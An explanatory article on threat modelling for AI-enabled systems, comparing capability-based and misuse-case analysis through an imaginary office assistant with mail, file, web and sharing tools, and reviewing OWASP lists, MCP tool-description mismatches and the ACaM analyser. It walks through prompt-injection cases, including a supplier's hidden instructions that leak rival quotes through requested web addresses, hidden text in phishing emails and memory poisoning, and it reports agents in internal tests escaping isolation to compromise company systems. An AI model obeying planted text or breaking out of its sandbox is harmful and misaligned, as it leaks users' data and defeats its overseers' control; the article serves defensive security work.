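# Capability-based and misuse-based threat modelling for AI-enabled software systems

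## What the two questions ask, and the system used as the example

Threat modelling means working out in advance what could go wrong in a system, so that its builders can prevent it or limit the damage. Software companies have done it since the late 1990s, mostly for programs whose behaviour is determined by their own code. An AI-enabled system is software that combines an AI model with tools, data, permissions and users. An analyst can start by asking what the system is able to do, or by asking who might misuse it and how. The two questions uncover different problems, so a team with limited time has to decide which to prioritise.

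### The four questions

Shostack (2024) writes in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* that four questions organise most modern threat modelling. Shostack, a security consultant who previously spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, settled on their wording between 2006 and 2014 and defends it in detail.

- *What are we working on?* The team describes the system, often as a diagram of where data flows. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building", because "building" tempts a team to reopen the whole product when it should look at the part it is changing now.
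- *What can go wrong?* The plain words let people answer without first agreeing on what counts as a threat.
- *What are we going to do about it?* A team can reduce a risk, remove it, accept it or pass it to someone else. "How do we fix it?" would hide most of those options.
- *Did we do a good job?* At first this meant a mechanical check that a diagram existed and that the team had found some threats. It grew to cover whether anyone fixed the problems, and whether the team would do the exercise again.

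The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* softens the last question to "a good enough job", which suits beginners, though Shostack thinks it draws attention away from the long term. The questions are not specific to any technology, and Onofri (2025) applied them to AI agents that browse the web on a user's behalf in *Threat Modeling Agentic AI Web Browsers*.

STRIDE is a checklist for answering "What can go wrong?" Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) set it out for Microsoft's product teams in *The threats to our products*. Its letters stand for six kinds of threat: spoofing a user's identity, tampering with data, repudiability (someone can do wrong and then deny it), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

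### An office assistant with five tools

The example system is an imaginary office assistant. An employee types a request, such as "find what the supplier quoted us in March and send the finance team a summary", and a language model carries it out with five tools. The assistant acts with the permissions of the employee using it, so it can search that person's mailbox and open any file that person can open. In the initial version, no tool call needs approval.

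| Tool | What it does | Returns private data? | Returns text outsiders wrote? | Can carry data out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_mail` | Searches the employee's mailbox | Yes | Yes | No |
| `read_file` | Opens a document in the company's file store | Yes | No, only staff write there | No |
| `fetch_page` | Downloads a web page | No | Yes | Yes, in the address it requests |
| `share_file` | Gives someone outside the company access to a file | No | No | Yes |
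| `send_mail` | Sends an email from the employee's account | No | No | Yes |

A single `search_mail` call can return both a confidential negotiation and an email from a stranger. `read_file` returns no text from outsiders, but only under the example's assumption that staff write everything in the file store. A real team would have to check that assumption, since one saved attachment from a supplier would make it false.

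The `fetch_page` row is the easiest to get wrong, because downloading a page looks like reading but also sends information out. *Flowsh* (2026) notes in its threat model for AI agents that a request to a web server reveals the requested address to whoever controls that server. If the address contains a salary figure, the figure has left the company, whether or not the page exists. Attackers could have used this route against ChatGPT's Mac app. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how planted instructions got into the app's memory feature and made it send the user's later conversations to an outside server by loading an invisible image whose address contained the data.

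OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses two terms from older security engineering that correspond to the columns on outsiders' text and outgoing data. A *source* is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a *sink* is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the office assistant, `search_mail` is a source, `share_file` and `send_mail` are sinks, and `fetch_page` is both.

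### What changes when the model picks the tools

In an ordinary mail program, a message leaves when someone presses Send, and an analyst can trace the routes from the mailbox to the network by reading the code. Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACaM* that decades of security tooling assume that the code fixes how a program's components interact, so reading it is enough to learn which component can reach which. That assumption doesn't hold when a model chooses its own tool calls.

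It does so through a simple loop, which *Flowsh* describes. The software passes the conversation so far to the model. If the model's reply requests a tool call, the software makes the call, adds the result to the conversation and passes the whole thing back to the model. The model therefore determines, while the system is running, whether the output of `search_mail` goes into a call to `fetch_page`. No line of the office assistant's code makes that connection. The code establishes only that any tool may follow any other. With five tools, that allows 125 different sequences of three calls, not counting differences in what the model might write into each call.

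Watching the system run doesn't show everything it might do, because the same input does not always produce the same result, as Onofri notes. In *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, Microsoft therefore tells analysts to consider ranges of behaviour, including rare and severe outcomes, instead of following a single path of execution as they once would have.

Permissions also become harder to set. An Android developer builds an app for a fixed set of tasks, picks the permissions those tasks need, and asks the user to agree to them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts this with agents, whose task arrives in ordinary language and can change partway through. The office assistant needs `send_mail` for the supplier summary but not when someone asks which meeting room is free, yet it has the tool in both cases.

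The older methods are still useful for the code around the model. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) applied STRIDE to OpenClaw, a program that runs AI agents, at three boundaries: where user input enters, where the program calls tools, and where it connects to the network. It found threats in four of STRIDE's six categories. Tampering needed two entries because hostile text can corrupt the prompt and hostile data can separately steer the tools.

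### Prompt injection

Tool results go back into the conversation, so anyone who writes text that a tool returns can influence what the model does next. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by hiding instructions in content that the model reads, such as an email, and the model follows them. Security writers often call this *indirect* prompt injection, to distinguish it from a user typing the overriding instructions directly.

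The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the resemblance misleads people. Developers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats a visitor's input as a command. A language model has no equivalent boundary, because it receives instructions and data as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore thinks developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, and advises them to estimate the possible damage by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools.

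*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a phishing campaign that the email-security company Barracuda analysed. Each email had a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden text meant to make any AI assistant summarising the inbox present the email as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda sells defences against such emails and did not give the campaign's scale, so the report establishes that attackers use the technique but gives little indication of how common it is.

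Success rates are similarly patchy. OpenAI describes a 2025 email attack on ChatGPT that worked half the time in testing when the user made one particular request. Models have since become more resistant to such attacks. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. For the office assistant, a more resistant model would lower the odds that a planted email succeeds, but it would not change the table of tools.

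### The two questions

An analyst can now put "What can go wrong?" in two ways.

The capability question is: *what can the whole system output, read, change or send, given its tools and permissions, whether or not anyone meant it to?*

The misuse question is: *who might use the system to cause a loss, and by what sequence of actions?*

An answer to the capability question is an inventory of what the system can do. For the office assistant, it would include "can send any file the employee can open to any email address". Santra and colleagues ask a version of this question about what AI agents can "access, exfiltrate, and propagate", and stress that the answer is the same whether the trigger is a malicious tool, an injected prompt or an honest mistake. An answer to the misuse question is a set of scenarios about people. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*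 (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as finding concrete, plausible ways for particular kinds of actor to cause harm, together with the damage to expect. A team can check an inventory against code and permission settings. Scenarios are harder to check for completeness, but they include information that an inventory lacks, such as what an attacker wants and how much effort the attacker would make to get it.

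The capability question is about *system capability*, meaning anything the whole system can output, read, change or send. This differs from *model capability*, which is what the AI model itself is skilled enough to do, such as finding a flaw in software. Shah and colleagues are concerned with model capability when they set tasks to measure whether a model could help someone do severe harm. One can be high while the other is low. A model that could write a working cyberattack has no way to launch it from a system whose only tool looks up train times, while a mediocre model with `read_file` and `send_mail` can still email the payroll to a stranger.

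The two questions also interact, because a skilled model may find routes that are missing from the inventory. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in internal tests with reduced safeguards, got around their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An inventory based on the agents' intended permissions would have omitted that route.

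*Capability-based security*, which is different from capability-based threat modelling, is a way of granting access with unforgeable tokens called capabilities. Each token identifies a resource and entitles its holder to use it, so a program can open a file only if it holds the token for that file. A team could build the office assistant this way and would still have to ask both questions.

### Three ways to lose the same file

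Suppose someone outside the company receives its payroll file. A departing employee might have told the assistant to send the file to a private address. Or an employee might have asked for a summary of the morning's mail, and one message contained hidden instructions to find the file and forward it. Or an employee might have asked the assistant to send "the March figures" to an accountant, and the model attached the payroll file by mistake. The last step in each case could be the same `send_mail` call with the same attachment.

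A narrow reading of the misuse question covers only the departing employee. Shah and colleagues define misuse this narrowly, as a user intentionally instructing the AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. The person who planted the email is not a user of the assistant, and the person who asked for the March figures had no bad intent. Shah and colleagues use "mistakes" for harm that the system causes unknowingly, and "misalignment" for cases where it knowingly acts against its developer's intent. A narrow definition makes sense for them because they are grouping risks that call for similar remedies. A team that used only this definition to list its threats would miss two of the three losses.

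One remedy is to read the misuse question more widely, so that anyone whose text reaches the model can count as a misuser, including the author of the planted email. Microsoft goes further and includes "accidental misuse", in which people rely on wrong outputs or apply them where they don't belong. This is close to how the field began, when Kohnfelder and Garg defined a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect on the system's resources. They also observed that damage done with an administrator's powers came more often from carelessness than treachery, typically from someone browsing the web while logged in with full privileges. But even on the wider reading, the analyst has to think of each person and each mistake. The capability question covers all three losses with one inventory entry, but it doesn't show which is likely.

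### The same choice in defence planning

American defence planners have argued over a similar choice for decades. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?* (2009), from 1961 to 2001 they planned against specific enemies, first the Soviet Union and then regional powers. The Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001), largely finished before the attacks of 11 September, announced a shift from this "threat-based" model to a "capabilities-based" one. It argued that the United States could not know which country or group would threaten it decades later, but could anticipate the means an adversary might use. Planners should therefore focus more on how an adversary might fight than on who it might be or where a war might occur.

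USNI News' *Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (2015) called the policy "intellectually lazy" because it excused planners from studying any actual opponent. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, advocates of the ground forces complained that it favoured advanced weapons for hypothetical conflicts over the soldiers already fighting. By 2009 Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, had partly reversed the policy, and the department was again relying heavily on scenarios about particular countries. Air & Space Forces Magazine objected that planning around named threats had left the country surprised by the Gulf War, Kosovo and 11 September, and argued for combining the two approaches. The magazine belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, which was losing fighters under Gates's plans, but its examples are a fair argument against relying on named threats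 alone.

Software teams have an easier task than the Pentagon did. The Pentagon had to estimate what other people's forces could do years ahead, whereas the builders of the office assistant are listing what their own system can reach with permissions they granted. The complaint about ignoring the actual opponent also applies to software, however. The table of five tools doesn't show who would want the payroll file, or whether a planted email is more likely than a careless attachment to cause its loss.

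## Asking how people might misuse the system

The usual way to identify how people might misuse a system is to write *misuse cases*. A misuse case describes a sequence of actions by which someone uses the system to cause a loss, and the *misuser* is the person or group who carries out those actions. The format adapts the *use case*, a short account of how someone uses software for an ordinary task, such as withdrawing cash from an ATM.

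McDermott and Fox (1999), in *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis*, called their version "abuse cases" and counted one as complete only when somebody suffers harm. An intruder seeing a session key, a secret that protects an exchange between two computers, is not yet an abuse case, but it becomes one if the intruder posts the key on a public website. Under this rule an analyst must name a victim and a loss, so "the attacker gains access" is not enough. Sindre and Opdahl, in *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, likewise require a completed sequence that ends in loss for the organisation or someone with a stake in it. They also supply a procedure and a form to fill in.

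### The procedure

Sindre and Opdahl treat naming the misusers and writing the misuse cases as a single step, but the procedure is easier to follow as two steps.

1. *List the ordinary uses.* The team writes down what people want from the system, ignoring security for the moment. As Sindre and Opdahl put it, "If there is nothing to use, there is nothing to misuse." For the office assistant, the list might begin with summarising the morning's mail, comparing suppliers' prices, pulling together the history of a project and sending a document to a customer.
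2. *Name the misusers.* "Competitor" is a better name than "attacker", because it brings a motive with it.
3. *Write the misuse cases.* A name and a sentence or two are enough at first. Detail can wait until the team has an overview.
4. *Link each misuse case to the ordinary use it exploits.* This matters because attackers can do much of their damage with a system's normal functions.

McDermott and Fox describe the misusers in more detail, covering each one's skills, long-term objectives and resources, including helpers and spare time. They also create a separate character for every insider who might turn hostile, so their model of a university security lab would have a Malicious Student as well as a Student. The threat model for the office assistant needs the same separation, because an employee who steals documents logs in with the same kind of account as one who summarises mail. McDermott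 and Fox warn that some customers are very sensitive about discussing insiders.

Sindre and Opdahl advise against choosing defences at this stage. The customer's wish to prevent something is a requirement, but how to prevent it is a design decision, and a team that makes that decision too early may choose the wrong defence. Once the team has provisionally chosen its defences, it can repeat the analysis to look for remaining vulnerabilities.

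The links from step 4 also help the team decide whether a function is worth including. A function may be cheap to build and nice to have, yet allow a misuse that is very expensive to prevent. That protection is part of the function's cost, and Sindre and Opdahl suggest that the team may do better to drop the function. In the office assistant, `share_file` is a candidate for removal if employees rarely share files with outsiders.

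### One misuse case in full

Sindre and Opdahl's form has many fields, of which five are the most important. The *misuser profile* records who the misuser is, what they want and how skilled they need to be. *Preconditions* are what must be true of the system for the misuse to work. The *basic path* is the sequence of actions by which the misuser succeeds. The *worst-case threat* is the outcome if nobody stops the misuse. *Capture points* are places along the path where the system could prevent or detect it.

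They keep preconditions separate from *assumptions*, which must also hold but which the system can't guarantee. In their example, a crook obtains the operator's password for an online shop. One precondition is that the shop allows the operator to log on over the network, and one assumption is that the operator does so. The distinction is useful because a team can block the misuse by making any precondition false.

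Here is the form for the office assistant. The misuser is a supplier who wants to know what its rivals have quoted.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Learn the rival quotes |
| Ordinary use exploited | Comparing a supplier's published prices with the quotes in the mailbox |
| Misuser profile | A supplier bidding for a contract. It has no account with the company, but it controls its own website. It needs modest technical skill and wants to win at the highest price it can. |
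| Preconditions | The assistant can use `search_mail` and `fetch_page` in the same conversation. No tool call needs approval. |
| Assumptions | An employee asks for a comparison while the planted text is online. The model follows the planted text. |
| Basic path | 1. The supplier hides instructions on its price page, telling AI assistants to request a further page whose address contains the competing quotes. 2. An employee asks the assistant to compare prices. 3. The assistant finds the rival quotes with `search_mail`. 4. It opens the price page with `fetch_page` and reads the hidden instructions. 5. It calls `fetch_page` again, with the quotes in the address. 6. The supplier's server records the address. |
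| Alternate paths | The supplier puts the instructions in an email. The instructions tell the assistant to use `send_mail`. |
| Capture points | Before step 5, the software could block addresses that the model has composed itself, or ask the employee to approve them. After step 6, a log of requested addresses could reveal the leak. |
| Worst-case threat | The supplier bids just below its cheapest rival when it would have gone lower. The company overpays and never finds out. |
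| Who loses | The company, and the rival suppliers who quoted in confidence |

The supplier never logs in to the assistant. The employee who triggers the leak does nothing unusual and gets a correct price comparison. Blocking composed addresses would close the basic path even if the model followed the planted text, but the alternate path through `send_mail` needs its own capture point.

### Three more in outline

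An employee who wants to harm a colleague could ask the assistant for everything that mentions the colleague's name, arranged by date. Employees would ordinarily make the same kind of request to compile the history of a project. The employee already had permission to read each message and document, but might never have put together the sick days, the complaint from a client and the request for a pay rise. At worst, the employee could use the result in a campaign of harassment. No data has to leave the company, so a control that monitors only outgoing data would miss this misuse.

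Røstad, in *An extended misuse case notation*, analysed a similar problem in hospitals. Staff can override the normal limits on patient records in an emergency, when there is no time to register the patient to the right ward. Because the override must always be available, staff can also use it to snoop. Røstad extended Sindre and Opdahl's diagrams to show insiders separately from outsiders and to label such functions as vulnerabilities. For the hospital, Røstad proposed audit records and training, which leave the override in place. A company faces much the same choice with the office assistant's search function, because removing it would remove most of the product.

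The employee who sends documents to a competitor may have accepted a job there. They ask the assistant for the current price lists and the largest customers' contracts, then tell it to share them with an outside address. The corresponding ordinary use is sending a document to a customer, and the misuse requires that `share_file` accept any address without approval. Someone with a mailbox could do the same by hand, so the team has to ask how much the assistant helps. It may help a good deal if the employee doesn't know where the contracts are.

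The outsider who writes to the inbox exploits the morning summary. Posing as a regular supplier, a fraudster sends an email about a new bank account, with hidden instructions for any AI assistant to describe the change as already confirmed. The employee reads the summary, skips the original and pays the next invoice to the fraudster. This resembles the phishing campaign that Barracuda analysed, and it needs only `search_mail`, which can't send data out. An analyst who checked only how data could leave the company would miss this attack, because an employee who trusts the summary makes the payment.

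The misusers in these cases are very different, and the form doesn't rank them, so a team still has to estimate how likely each one is to try.

### Orphan misuses

People can enter any attack in a form like this, including attacks that have nothing to do with the system. Dashti and Radomirović (2018), in *An Anti-Pattern for Misuse Cases*, call a misuse case an "orphan misuse" if it doesn't use any of the system's ordinary functions.

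Their example is a political party's website where visitors can register. To stop two people from registering with the same email address, the site displays an error when an address already has an account. An adversary can therefore enter a public figure's address and learn from the error that this person has an account and probably sympathises with the party. The code works as intended, and the leak comes from the registration function, so an analyst can find it by thinking about registration.

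Fixing this problem can create another, so the analysis has to continue. The site can give every visitor the same response and send the details by email. If the address is new, the email contains a link to finish registering. If the address already has an account, the owner gets a notice that someone tried to register with it. The adversary can't read the owner's email, so they don't learn whether the account exists. But they can now use the form to send unwanted email to strangers, so the site also has to limit how many messages it sends to each address.

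An analyst could instead have written "command injection", a close relative of SQL injection. That would be an orphan, since it threatens almost any badly written website and gives no insight into this one. Dashti and Radomirović think analysts fall back on famous attacks when they don't know where to begin. Orphans can also be too vague. One published analysis of a bank gives "check money laundering" as the remedy for the threat "launder money". Even one of Sindre and Opdahl's examples contains an orphan, listing "get privileges" as a misuse of registering a customer.

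Dashti and Radomirović's main advice is to start with a use and work out how someone could misuse it. They advise against starting with an adversary and brainstorming, because the possibilities never run out. Sindre and Opdahl's steps instead begin with the misusers. Both orders are useful for the office assistant. Starting with the morning summary leads fairly directly to the false bank details, but the risk in "comparing prices" is easier to see by starting with the suppliers, who would like to see each other's quotes.

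Prompt injection is an awkward case for their rule. It threatens nearly every use of the assistant that involves reading, so "prompt injection" on its own is an orphan. Dashti and Radomirović can leave command injection out of the analysis because programmers can deal with it later by dedicated means, such as testing and code inspection. David C warns that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, so a team can't postpone it in the same way. The sensible compromise is to include it as a step in particular misuse cases, as in the supplier's price page, where the form also has to state who planted the text and what they gain.

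There is little evidence for the orphan rule itself. Dashti and Radomirović leave an industrial study for future work and report only that their students stopped listing arbitrary attacks once every misuse case had to include a given function.

### What practitioners found with misuse cases

*Industrial experiences with Misuse Cases* (2005), a Norwegian master's thesis, used workshops and interviews to study one software team as it adopted the method. The team found misuse cases easy to learn and use, with good results for the time they took. Sindre supervised the thesis, and it relied on one team's impressions, which can't show how many threats the team overlooked.

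A later experiment is a better test because it compares misuse cases with a rival method. In *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* (2014), Karpati, Redda and colleagues had practitioners use misuse cases and *attack trees* at their own workplaces. An attack tree is a diagram that starts from an attacker's goal and branches into the ways of reaching it. Practitioners tended to find more threats with attack trees, which confirmed the results of two earlier experiments with students. Misuse cases tended to direct people towards threats from earlier stages of development. Karpati and colleagues recommend using both. The finding that attack trees revealed more threats is more credible because Sindre and Opdahl, who were among the researchers, were reporting a result against their own method.

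Neither study involved a language model. Their results support using misuse cases early, while the design is still easy to change, but don't suggest that misuse cases will produce a complete list of threats.

### Ready-made lists

A team can also consult existing lists of threats. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes several. In August, OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its Top 10 for applications built on large language models, which gives example attacks and suggested defences for each entry.

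Prompt injection is at the top of OWASP's list, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. *Excessive agency*, which rose from sixth place to third, means that a system can take damaging actions because it has too many functions, too many permissions or too much freedom to act without approval. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), prompt injection would not have made the list on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the danger, so a team should treat the ranking partly as a survey of expert concern.

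OWASP has a separate list for agents, which are AI systems that plan and act through tools. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) links most of its ten entries to real incidents. One entry, "agent goal hijack", covers planted instructions that redirect an agent, as in EchoLeak, where hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data. Another, "human-agent trust exploitation", covers polished explanations that persuade people to approve something harmful.

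MITRE ATLAS, from the American research organisation MITRE, catalogues the techniques that attackers use against AI systems and groups them by the attacker's immediate aim, such as gaining access or extracting data. It is more useful for working out the steps in a misuse case than for deciding which misuse cases to write. OWASP maps the 2026 entries in its own list to ATLAS.

Dashti and Radomirović blame top-ten lists for orphan misuses. A team can avoid the problem by asking, for each entry, which of its own uses the threat could exploit. Goal hijack fits the supplier's price page, and trust exploitation fits the false bank details. The office assistant can't run code or communicate with other agents, so the team can set aside "unexpected code execution" and "insecure inter-agent communication" until that changes. Checking a list this way can help the team find what it forgot when it wrote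 its own cases.

### Three techniques on one system

Several researchers have built such lists into complete threat-modelling techniques for AI. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (July 2026) compared three of these techniques on a real product. They searched the research literature, narrowed 337 papers to eight and chose the three techniques because they suited systems with generative AI.

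- The AI-as-a-Service (AIaaS) framework groups what needs protecting into data, model, environment and process, and gives a list of threats based on STRIDE for each group.
- ADMIn organises known attacks by their target: the training dataset, the model or the system's input.
- ThreatFinderAI is a software tool. The analyst draws the system with special symbols for items such as prompts and models, and the tool helps to identify threats using ATLAS and another OWASP collection.

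The product, from a small company, reads emails from customers, including PDF attachments, and writes market reports for them. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied each technique to the four processes that involve generative AI and to the data flowing in and out of them. They then checked which categories of OWASP's 2025 list the resulting threats covered. The table adds each category's position in the 2026 list, following the order in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

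| Category in the 2025 list | What goes wrong | 2026 position | Techniques that covered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text the model reads changes its behaviour | 1 | ADMIn, ThreatFinderAI |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The system reveals confidential data | 2 | All three |
| Supply chain | A model or component from outside is unsafe | 4 | None |
| Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the data or the model | 5 | All three |
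| Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output unchecked | 10 | None |
| Excessive agency | The system can do more than it should | 3 | None |
| System prompt leakage | The developer's hidden instructions get out | 8, as "hidden context exposure" | None |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Someone exploits the index used to look up documents | 9 | Did not apply |
| Misinformation | People or software rely on false output | 7 | None |
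| Unbounded consumption | Someone runs up costs or overloads the system | 6 | All three |

ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI each covered four of the nine categories that applied, and the AIaaS framework covered three. All three did best on threats that enter through data or the model's inputs. They missed excessive agency and supply-chain risks, which OWASP's contributors now rank third and fourth.

Seven members of the company's development team then rated the techniques. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on every question, including the effort required. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". All three techniques scored lowest on threats that involve people's behaviour, such as relying too heavily on the model's output. But the developers had only read a report of the results, not used the techniques themselves.

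The comparison involved one system, and the researchers decided for themselves which threats matched which category. It measured agreement with OWASP's list, so a technique got no credit for finding a threat outside the ten categories. Nobody attacked the product to find out which threats were real. The gaps are still informative, because the missing categories describe familiar failures. The false bank details are a case of misinformation, and `share_file` without approval is a case of excessive agency. None of the three techniques was misuse-case analysis, so the scores don't show how well a team using Sindre and Opdahl's form would have done.

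### When nobody can list the uses

Misuse-case analysis starts with a list of the system's uses, and if a use is missing, the team has no reason to ask how someone might misuse it. The designers of an online shop can list its functions because the set is limited. The office assistant accepts any request an employee can type. Its builders may have thought of project histories and supplier quotes, but an employee might ask it to work out who is likely to resign, or to write in a manager's style. Each new request is a new use that nobody adds to the threat model.

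Dashti and Radomirović met a milder version of this problem in mobile operating systems, which offer app developers so many functions that analysing the misuse of each becomes very complex. Those functions are at least documented, whereas the assistant's documentation lists its five tools but not the uses that employees invent for them as they go.

One reply is that companies deploy even general-purpose models for particular jobs. The product that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied has four tasks, which an analyst can go through in an afternoon: processing email, generating reports, registering customers and displaying a dashboard. The language model inside could also write poems or plan holidays, but the surrounding software sends it customers' emails and records to get reports back.

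The reply works when the software enforces the limits. Suppose the company turned the office assistant into a purchasing assistant that could search only the purchasing department's mailbox and had no `share_file` tool. The employee compiling a file on a colleague would find much less, and no one could misuse `share_file`. If the company merely instructed the model to discuss nothing but purchasing, anyone who got the model to ignore that instruction, including the author of a planted email, could still misuse the assistant in the old ways. Narrowing the assistant would also make it less useful to a company that bought it so that employees could ask it anything.

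Such a company can list uses more coarsely, as "find information about a person" or "send something to an outsider". Sindre and Opdahl's form allows for this with a field for the level of abstraction. Automated searches for harmful chains of tool calls can also find uses that nobody thought of. Coarse uses are easier to list completely, but they give the analyst less information about who would want what. At the coarsest level, the uses become "read mail", "open files", "fetch pages", "share files" and "send mail". This is the list of tools, so the analyst is now asking what the system can do instead of how people might misuse it.

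## Listing what the system can reach

The table of the office assistant's five tools is a first list of what the system can do, but it relies on a one-line description of each tool. For example, the table records that `read_file` can't carry data out because its description is "opens a document in the company's file store". Whether that is true depends on the tool's code and the permissions of the account that runs it. A team that wrote all five tools can check both, but many teams connect tools that other people wrote, often through a shared standard.

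### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 so that people would no longer have to carry out a model's suggestions by hand (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*).

An MCP *server* is a program that offers one or more tools. The AI application contains an MCP *client*, which requests a list of the server's tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a plain-language description and a specification of the inputs it accepts. The application passes this to the model. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the request to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result. If the office assistant worked this way, one server might offer `search_mail` and `send_mail`, and another `fetch_page`.

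The model chooses tools from their descriptions and never sees their code, and nothing in the protocol checks that a description matches what the server will run. Developers can add annotations to a tool, such as a hint that it only reads data. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project warns on its blog that a server can give that hint and still delete the user's files.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

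*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the documentation of 10,240 MCP servers with their code. A language model summarised both, and software measured how far the summaries agreed. Agreement was below 80% for 1,393 servers, about 13%. One server in the study connects to a trading platform, and its documentation omits the functions that place and cancel real orders. Another is documented as read-only, but its code can change user records.

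In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared each tool's code with the description that models read. The two didn't match for 1,907 of 19,200 tools (10%), and 35% of the 2,214 servers had at least one such tool. The 10% figure is a share of tools, so it doesn't measure the same thing as the 13% figure.

Neither figure is the share of dangerous tools. The most common mismatch Shi and colleagues found, at 35% of cases, was a description of features that the code lacked. Usually this means only that a task fails, but the missing feature can be a safeguard. One tool was described as asking for the user's approval before submitting an order to an exchange, but its code submitted the order without asking.

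In about a quarter of the mismatches (roughly 470 tools, or 2.5% of the total), the description omitted a side effect, such as changing stored data or sending it elsewhere. These omissions matter most when listing capabilities. One tool was described as converting a "local PDF file" but uploaded the file to an outside service. If `read_file` relied on such a converter, the "No" in the table's last column would be wrong, because every PDF the assistant opened would leave the company even without an attacker.

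Shi and colleagues used a language model to find the mismatches, then checked 400 of its classifications by hand. Of the 200 flagged tools they checked, 8 had no mismatch, and the model had missed mismatches in 5 of the 200 tools it had passed. Since it passed about eight times as many tools as it flagged, the true number of mismatches is probably a little above 1,907.

### What permissions add

A tool can work as described and still have access to more files than it should, because an MCP server on someone's computer can normally open any file that person can. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, found an example in Anthropic's server for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. The server's `git_add` tool, which marks files for inclusion in the next saved version of a project, also accepted files from outside the project. An attacker who could influence the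 model's request could use the tool to add a file of passwords, and a second tool, which displays pending changes, would then return the contents. Asking the user to approve each call wouldn't restrict which files the server could open.

To find such cases, Huang and colleagues planted a fake credential outside the folder that a tool needed, then ran three tests. The attack had to reveal the credential when the tool ran normally. When a sandbox limited the files the tool could open, an ordinary request had to succeed and the attack had to fail. They confirmed 150 cases this way. They also report that 16.4% of 4,806 servers could access files although their category had nothing to do with files. This is a reason to examine those servers more closely, but some may need the access. For example, a tool that remembers a user's preferences may have to save them somewhere.

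The list therefore needs to record both what each tool's code does and what its permissions would allow. Suppose `search_mail` only searches, but the login it uses can also delete messages. A flaw in the tool or a careless update could let it delete them, so deletion belongs on the list. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes software that checks an agent's code and configuration files for problems such as excessive permissions and exposed credentials.

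The team also has to repeat this listing. In a census of 21,643 MCP servers, *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) found that half of those with several versions had changed what they advertised, often silently.

### How ACaM builds the list

A reviewer can read the code of five tools in an afternoon, but the work gets harder when tools share helper functions and stored data, because one tool may save a secret that another sends out. Santra and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University and IBM built ACaM to automate this analysis for agents written in Python. It works out capabilities from the code rather than from the tools' descriptions, which can be misleading.

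Their worked example is an agent with two tools:

- `get_news` reads an access token for a news service, saves it in a piece of shared memory called `STATE`, and uses it to fetch headlines.
- `sync_prefs` sends everything in `STATE` to a server that stores the user's preferences.

Each tool looks harmless. Together they send the token to a server that has no use for it.

The first step in ACaM is to draw a graph of the agent. The *components* are pieces of program logic: the main control loop, the tools and their helper functions. The language model also gets a node, although it has no source code to analyse. The *conduits* are channels for data, such as files, databases, network requests and shared memory. Arrows show which component calls which, and which conduits each one reads or writes. The example has four conduits: `STATE`, the two network requests, and the environment variable (a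 setting outside the program) that holds the token. At this stage the graph shows that both tools use `STATE`, but not that the token passes through it.

ACaM then labels each conduit public, internal or secret, in rising order of sensitivity. "Public" means that an attacker could reach the channel, so all network requests are public. Fixed rules label `STATE` internal, and label the token's variable secret because its name indicates a credential. A language model also proposes a label for each conduit, and ACaM keeps the more sensitive of the two. The model can therefore mark something as secret that the rules missed, but can't lower a label they assigned.

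ACaM then uses *static analysis*, which examines code without running it, to trace data from the components that write it to those that read it. `get_news` puts the token into `STATE`, so ACaM raises the label on that part of `STATE` to secret before the analysis reaches `sync_prefs`. ACaM tracks untrusted data separately because text from a web page has the lowest label, and on a single scale, combining it with a secret would erase the record that an outsider wrote part of the result.

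ACaM uses these traces to fill in the same 19 properties for every component.

| Group | Number | What the properties record |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | Whether the component reads or writes secrets, shared memory, files, or databases and similar stores; whether it uses cryptography |
| External reach | 4 | Whether it makes network calls, receives outside input, starts other programs, or runs generated code |
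| Movement of secrets | 4 | Whether a secret goes to another component, into the tool's result, or to an outside destination; the label on the component's output |
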